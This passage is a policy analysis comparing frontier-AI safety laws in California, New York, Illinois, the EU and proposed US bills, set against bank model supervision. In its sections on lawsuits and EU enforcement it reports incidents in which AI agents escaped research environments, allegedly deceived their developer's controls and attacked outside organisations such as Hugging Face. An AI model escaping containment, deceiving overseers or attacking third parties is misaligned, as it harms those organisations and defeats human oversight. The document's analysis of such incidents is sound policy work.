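The ban on false statements comes closest to covering this developer's conduct. If the developer had written that the model "poses no catastrophic risk", a court could compare that claim with the act's definition rather than with the developer's own threshold. The twelve novices' success would be strong evidence that the claim was false. To defend the statement, the developer would have to show that it was both reasonable and made in good faith. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to mention only the threshold.

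An employee who ran the trial could lawfully warn the Attorney General, because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover serious danger as well as breaches of the act. The Attorney General would then know about the danger but could not charge a violation of SB 53, and would have to look for a violation of some other law.

It is also unclear how much the public would learn, because the act requires a summary of the results and a company might argue that "below our threshold" is adequate. A reader needs both numbers, 12 and 18, to see what the company has accepted.

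Suppose the developer's next model helps 19 volunteers succeed, and the company raises its threshold to 20. It doesn't need anyone's consent, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It is less clear whether the company could release the model before publishing the new framework, since the act also requires it to publish the framework it follows. A European bank would need permission before changing a credit model in a way that materially lowered its capital requirement.

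Suppose a more careful competitor sets its threshold at 5 out of 20 and commits to having an outside laboratory test its safeguards before it releases any model above that level. Its model helps six volunteers, so the company installs the safeguards, but it releases the model a week before the laboratory finishes. It has broken its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, although its product is probably much safer than the first developer's. The penalty might be small, because it depends on the severity of the violation. Even so, the act gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep demanding or precise commitments out of the framework.

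### New York: a regulator without a power to reject

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, initially set a standard that did not depend on the developer. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a court could have considered whether a threshold of 18 out of 20 was reasonable.

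Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one modelled on California's. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not ban unreasonably risky releases. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. This wording is slightly stricter than California's, but the lax developer in the example would still satisfy it, because it described its threshold in full detail.

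The main addition is an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also licenses and examines banks. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements. One example in the act is requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. Until the office requires this, developers only have to post their frameworks online, where officials can read the same redacted version as the public.

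A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, plus any further information the office demands. The act does not let the office refuse a complete statement because the developer's safety measures are poor. It also does not let the office reject a framework or order a change to one. The office would probably need new legislation to do either, since its extra rulemaking power concerns reporting and publication.

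A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day on top of any fees it owes. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company in the large tier. For other violations, the state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office, which is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act. She had chosen its leader and was still hiring staff (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney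 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

These first steps concern registration and enforcement, and they show little about how far DIGIT will use its rulemaking power. The department has experience turning general duties into detailed ones. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation, for example, requires banks and insurers to declare every year whether they comply. If DIGIT required developers by rule to submit unredacted frameworks and full test results, New York would come much closer to supervisory review, although the office would still have no express power to act on a weak framework.

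### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois passed its law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law largely repeats California's, but from 2028 a large developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent in auditing and have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copies or notes.

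The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The report must describe material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

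In the example of the lax threshold, an auditor would look for the records of the trial and check that 12 volunteers had succeeded, that the company had reported the trial fairly and that managers had followed the framework when they approved the release. These checks are useful because an outsider has only the description in the developer's transparency report. The ECB's inspectors also had to go back to banks' records to find errors that a written description would not have shown.

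But the auditor would then report that the developer had complied. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a threshold of 18 out of 20 is adequate, whether a trial with 20 volunteers is large enough or whether the model was safe to release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is accurate, but the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own rules. An auditor could add a warning about the threshold, but the developer, which decides whom to hire for the next year's audit, would not welcome it.

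The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Even if the officials ask for the report, the developer may apply the redactions the act permits. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can read the full work of a bank's validators and auditors and question the people who did it.

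### How little is yet in force

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
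| Fees from developers to fund oversight | None in the act | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the later Illinois dates give developers time to build compliance programmes. Because of those dates, nobody yet knows how well a compulsory audit of a frontier framework works. The first public summaries of reported incidents are due from California in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

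Federal action could change these dates or the laws themselves. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. The White House told Spangler that a patchwork of state rules would harm American innovation. California's act does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

### What developers have published and changed

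Most of the evidence on the quality of frameworks predates the laws. In December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%.

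Almost none of the companies stated a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, said what capability would make them pause development, or searched systematically for risks they had not thought of. A low score shows how far a framework is from a demanding ideal that SaferAI chose, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. SB 53 doesn't require numerical limits or a point for pausing development, so a framework with a very low score could still be legal. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, described earlier, suggests that the large developers have since added detail but that numerical thresholds are still sometimes missing.

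Developers have also used their freedom to revise their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and OpenAI's own assessment that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. A bank, by contrast, cannot cut its capital requirement on the grounds that a competitor has a lax model.

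Anthropic keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary safety policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped an earlier commitment to hold back more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The new version also added regular public risk reports, which made it stronger in that respect. SB 53 penalises broken commitments but sets no minimum for what a company must commit to, so a company can put its most ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy that the state cannot enforce.

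### Accusations and lawsuits

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards against the model acting outside human control. The group argued that the framework required those safeguards because of the rating. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

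When a bank and its supervisor disagree about a minimum requirement, the supervisor decides what the requirement means, subject to the courts. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the disputed sentence, interpreted it and applied it to its own product. The Attorney General could have asked a court to reject OpenAI's interpretation, but OpenAI could have rewritten the text within the month.

The second accusation was that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported this complaint by the Midas Project in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is much easier to show that a document is missing than that a clause was misread, so SB 53 handles this kind of breach best. Both accusations came from outsiders who had read public documents closely, which is some evidence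 that publication works as its supporters hope.

California's largest case so far has a different basis. The state Attorney General's office announced in November that it was suing OpenAI over a cyberattack (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later.

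SB 53 may not require a report of this incident. The complaint's opening pages describe no death or injury, and damage far below $1 billion would not count as a catastrophic risk coming true. The best argument for a duty to report would be that the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a court rejected that argument, an AI developer could lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it as a critical safety incident.

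The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws have a practical advantage because they let a court order a company to change what it does, while SB 53's enforcement clause for frameworks provides only for a penalty. Four advocacy groups also used the unfair competition law that month to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for court orders against all five.

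The Attorney General's case depends partly on the allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Published safety claims can therefore expose a company to liability under other laws, even if it has not broken SB 53.

### The case for publication

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics and policy experts prepared for Newsom and published in June 2025. It argued that governments and the public know too little about how developers test and secure their models, and that better information would improve accountability, competition and trust. It cited as warnings the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had internal research on the harm their products did long before the public could see it, which delayed good policy.

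The legislature adopted much of this reasoning in the act's opening findings. It observed that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. It reasoned that compulsory reporting would bring the others up to that level and spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The expert report had named third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the corresponding finding in SB 53 omits only third-party evaluation.

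Supporters can also point out that three states now share nearly the same definitions and duties, so a developer can use one set of documents for all three. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed their shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard. Industry support makes the laws easier to pass and apply, but it may also be a sign that they require little that the largest companies were not already doing.

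A company that sets its own standard can set it as low as it likes, as the example of the 20 volunteers illustrates. Supporters reasonably reply that in 2025 no official knew the right threshold for biological risk, and that a regulator who had to approve one would probably have copied it from the companies. A number fixed in law might also have been out of date within a year. Publication lets outsiders compare thresholds and see which are lax, and legislators can then set a minimum on better evidence. Banking developed in a somewhat similar order, since large banks were measuring value at risk for their own purposes before regulators let them use it to calculate capital requirements.

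That history supports only part of the answer. When regulators accepted banks' trading models in 1996, they let the banks choose the statistical method but set the confidence level, holding period and multiplier themselves. They could decide that a bank should plan for the worst day in a hundred without knowing which model was best. California could likewise have required developers to test for particular dangers, or to publish results next to their thresholds, without claiming to know where every threshold should be.

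The answer also assumes that somebody will react to a lax threshold before it leads to harm. Customers may not, because the product is useful to them and the victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers. Journalists and watchdogs can embarrass a company, but neither they nor the officials who receive its reports can make it change its framework. The legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings. It stated that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which SB 53 does not make a legal duty.

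## The European Union: frameworks sent to a regulator that can intervene

A developer that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it breaks no rule in California. In the European Union, it would have to justify the threshold to a regulator, which could demand the test results, examine the model and order it off the market. But the developer doesn't need the regulator's approval to release the model.

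The rules come from the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers have had to obey these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

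### What the act requires

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The act sets light duties for developers of all such models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, requires a developer to document how it trained and tested the model, give that documentation to the AI Office on request, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

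Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Under *Art. 52 AI Act*, on ai-act-law.eu, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notice.

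*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. The duty to mitigate matters most for the comparison with California because it does not depend on what the developer wrote in its framework. A developer could follow its own framework exactly and still break the act if its safeguards were inadequate.

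The act contains little detail on how to do any of this. Independent experts supplied it in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and approved the following month. Officials therefore approved a general standard, as bank regulators did when they wrote the minimum requirements for internal models, but nobody approves the framework that a particular company writes to meet that standard.

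### From framework to model report

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company's framework must contain. A company that has signed the code must sort each serious risk into measurable tiers, defined by what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must describe the safeguards each tier requires, explain why a model that meets these conditions is acceptably safe, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

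The developer runs lighter tests throughout a model's development. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, tests the model for them, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

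The developer must write a model report containing all test results relevant to systemic risk, a detailed justification for releasing the model, and the conditions under which that justification would fail. For each test, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more, so it can check some of the developer's scoring itself. The developer also includes any available reports by outside evaluators, or explains why it did not use an outside evaluator.

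| Event | What the AI Office receives from a signatory | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches the computing threshold | Notice required by the act | Within two weeks, or earlier if the developer knows it will reach the threshold |
| Company adopts or updates its framework | The full, unredacted text | Within five business days |
| Release | The model report, redacted only where national security law requires it | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later with permission for a delay |
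| Report updated | The new report | Within five business days; at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Serious incident | A first report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Suppose a developer without a framework notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and releases its model on 1 September. It must adopt a framework within four weeks of the notice, so the AI Office has the text by 7 June. The office may not see the final test results until 1 September. It may not get the full report until 22 September if it has already received an interim version and considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The interim version must justify the release but need not include the full test results. A developer that releases its model sooner after the notice must still adopt its framework two weeks before release, which could leave the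 AI Office about a week to read it.

The developer does not have to wait for an answer to any of these documents, whereas a bank that had applied to use IRB had to wait for a decision. The code sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond, and silence has no legal effect, so the Commission can still object months later. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

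### The lax threshold in Europe

Suppose the developer that set its biological-weapons threshold at 18 of 20 volunteers, and released its model when 12 succeeded, had signed the EU code. It would have had to justify that threshold and explain what safety margin it had allowed. The AI Office would also have received the test result, which the developer could perhaps have left out of its public summary in California.

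An official who read the report could ask why the developer considered 12 successes acceptable when almost nobody managed the task without the model. If the answer was poor, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. But the model would already be in use, and the developer could point out that the code calls for "appropriate" tiers without giving a number.

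If the developer later raised its threshold to 20, it would have to send the AI Office the new framework and an explanation of the change within five business days, but it would not need consent.

### What the Commission can do

*Article 91* of the act (Mishcon's edition) lets the Commission demand the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers are watching whether the office will make such requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. Routine requests would make the office more like a bank supervisor, which can ask for files even when there has been no scandal.

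The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92*, in RGPD's edition, allows these evaluations to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information the Commission has gathered is not enough. A warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says that a simple majority of the panel can issue one.

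*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it when evaluating the model. This access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests officials run. This access is at least as deep as the access ECB inspectors had to banks' records, but the Commission must first decide to evaluate a particular model.

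If the Commission finds a problem, it can "request" measures under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), and it can fine a developer that ignores a request. It can require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also accept a developer's promise to reduce a risk and make the promise binding.

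The article's general power to require compliance covers the act's duties on documentation and on developers based outside the EU, but not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission may therefore have to complete an evaluation, which takes time and requires access to the model, before it can order better safeguards. A breach of Article 55 can still lead to a fine.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

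### Close to a veto, but still not permission

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has a power that comes close to a veto: it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold, so the Commission will often know about a model before its release and could act in time.

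But the regulator can't delay a model's release merely because it hasn't finished reading the file. It must show a risk of serious damage and make a preliminary finding that the developer has probably broken the act. It would often have to make that finding without the final model report, which isn't due until release. A developer might also challenge the order in court, because this power appears in the implementing regulation but not among the measures listed in Article 93.

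The burden of proof also falls on the Commission, whereas a bank applying to use IRB had to persuade its supervisor. If the AI Office is overworked, models are released unexamined.

### Developers that have not signed

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. The act still applies to developers that do not sign. Under Article 55, they must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means or, once an official European standard exists, follow that standard.

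The Commission assesses the alternative, but this is not prior approval, because the act does not make the developer wait for the assessment before releasing a model. The act also sets no date for submitting the evidence, and the code's timetable does not bind the developer. The AI Office could therefore have less information on release day about a company that has rejected the code than about one that has accepted it. To get the missing information, it would have to demand documents, which it could not compel anyone to provide before August 2026.

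Signing the code has some advantages for a developer. The developer knows in advance roughly what the AI Office will look for, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### The first questions

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name them, but said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

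By October, attention had turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, and California is now suing the company over the incident. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

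Virkkunen has said that the requests to developers of the most advanced models cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

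On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisation based in the EU. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but the Commission can demand information or evaluate a model without them.

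These first steps show that the AI Office will reject an inadequate voluntary answer and insist on a better one, but they came after the harm had occurred. The Commission has not publicly stopped or delayed a release, so nobody knows how it would use its powers against a model that looked dangerous but had not yet hurt anyone.

### Whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test

Several lawyers doubt that the act reaches these incidents, because both happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, identifies two provisions that support this view. One excludes research and development before release from the act's scope, and the other excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. If a court read these provisions literally,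 an experimental model that broke out of a laboratory would not yet legally be a general-purpose model, and its developer would owe none of the duties described above.

In response, the Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty excluded everything before release. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that the duty begins at release and that "development" refers only to how a released model was built.

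The code supports the Commission's reading, since signatories promise to assess risk throughout a model's life and to continue development only if the risk is acceptable. They also promise to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. On its face, this covers the attack on Hugging Face, which may fall outside California's narrower definition of an incident. However, the code is voluntary and cannot extend the underlying law.

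The Commission could also argue that a model was legally on the market even if the company had not sold it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into a system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that relies on such a model for its daily work might therefore have duties before any customer sees it. It is much less clear that running an experiment puts a system into service.

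Whether the exemption applies may depend as much on the facts as on the wording. It covers only testing before release, so it would give little protection to a company testing a version already on sale. The act also denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an accidental attack on a stranger's computers.

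If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission's powers will begin only at release. Developers run their most capable models internally first, so those powers would not cover a growing part of the danger. Banking supervisors did not face this problem with IRB, because they examined a bank's model while it was still on trial and could not yet reduce the bank's capital requirement.

### Objections from developers and from advocates of stricter rules

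Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the act has some basis, since the act does not mention risk tiers, five random samples or six-monthly updates. The usual reply, that a company can stay out and comply in its own way, is only partly convincing because such a company has to guess what the Commission will accept. But the act's phrase "assess and mitigate" is so vague that a developer would probably face more legal uncertainty without a code.

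The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter worry that its duties will fall on too many companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to it. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations catches more companies each year, including some whose models are well behind the best. The code reduces the burden a little by letting smaller companies write shorter reports and by easing some duties for models that are no riskier than one already shown to be safe. A developer can also contest its classification, but it has to prove its case.

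Advocates of stricter rules object that the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and that the AI Office gets the evidence too late. Defenders of the code reply that a compulsory wait would delay every release, though most prove harmless, and that the Commission can intervene afterwards. That reply is weakest for models that people can download, because the Commission cannot recall copies they already have.

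The requirement to use the state of the art is supposed to stop developers from setting lax thresholds, but the code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. If all of them set their biological thresholds too high, a company could defend its own threshold by pointing to the others. The Basel Committee's comparison of banks similarly could not detect an error that every bank shared. The AI Office would need its own view of what is safe, and only 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety before its powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

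The public also sees less than it does under California's law. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Large developers that also operate in California must publish a framework there anyway, so outsiders lose little for now. But if the state laws were struck down or overridden, watchdogs such as the Midas Project would have much less to read, and the AI Office would be largely responsible for spotting broken commitments.

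## Bills in the US Congress that would require approval or allow a veto

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 3 December 2026 that would make AI developers in the United States wait for approval before releasing a model, much as banks had to wait before using IRB. In the European Union, a developer can release a model before officials have read its test results. Two other US proposals would let the government block a dangerous model without licensing every release. None of the three is law, and the federal government currently relies on voluntary reviews and on promises from the largest companies.

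### Three proposals

Schiff has announced a bill called the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised an earlier bill called the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws.

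| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard the model must meet | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal standard |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Does release wait? | Yes, for approval | Yes, for testing | Not for approval |
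| If officials find the model too dangerous | They withhold approval | The Commerce Secretary can block release | The government can block it |

Under a draft bill from June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed independent verification organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These private bodies would check developers' models and safety work.

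The bills would treat the developer with the lax threshold differently. Its model helped 12 of 20 untrained volunteers with a task similar to making a biological weapon, below the company's own danger threshold of 18. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could repeat the trial and compare the result with the government's standard. If that standard allowed no more than five successes, the company's threshold would no longer matter.

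Under the MONITOR Act, a verification organisation would test the model, and the developer would have to wait for approval. The outcome would depend on what the regulator told the testers to measure and what result it would accept. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation could report the 12 successes, but there would be no binding federal limit to compare them with. Officials would have to argue that this particular model was dangerous enough to block.

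The bills also raise the question of who bears the burden of proof. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. That would put the burden on the developer, as IRB put it on the bank. But the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, which may put part of the burden back on the government. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the model would stay off the market if the developer had to prove it safe but would be released if the Secretary had to prove it dangerous.

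### How long a decision could take

Hashim and colleagues give no time limit for a decision under any of the three bills. Any limit would need a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let models through unexamined when the agency was overworked, while treating it as refusal would block models just because the agency had a backlog.

Suppose five developers each submit a new model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and each review takes one team of experts 30 days. Two teams could finish about 24 reviews a year. After a year, about six models would be waiting, and the next to arrive would wait almost three months for its review to begin. A third team would prevent a lasting backlog.

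If the regulator could only block models, the six models would already be on the market without having been examined. Congress therefore has to choose whether a shortage of staff at the regulator should delay developers and their customers, as it would under an approval rule, or put the people a dangerous model might harm at risk, as it would under a veto.

### Models that never leave the company

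The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment as well as before release. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to release. If a developer spent three months using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have tested the model before that use began. Under a rule that covered only release, officials might not examine it until after the three months had ended.

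The SAFE AI Act could still leave a gap, because a company might argue that an experiment is not a deployment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in a research environment. The EU faces a similar dispute over whether its rules cover testing before release.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have relied on such a rule without proving that OpenAI had broken a safety standard. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even if evaluators miss a danger, but it works less well for catastrophes, because no company can pay for harm far greater than its assets.

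The SAFE AI Act also goes further than model approval. CAISI could make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and could enforce those limits. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. IRB approval had no real counterpart to these powers, since refusing a bank's model did not limit how fast the bank could grow.

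Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law. The government would need some of that time to write standards and recruit evaluators. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which Jacobs says are for serious and immediate dangers. Until routine testing began, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would lack the evidence that testing is supposed to provide. Warnings would most likely come from whistleblowers, voluntary reviews and the company itself.

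### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 and the December revision share a name but differ on state laws. Both grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June. The draft was 269 pages long (*Congress moves at tech pace*) and would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

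On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. But it identified the larger developers by how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), whereas California uses revenue. A spending test could cover a start-up that had spent billions of dollars but had too little revenue to fall into California's stricter tier.

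Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that H.R. 9925 would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The December revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three December proposals with a Republican sponsor.

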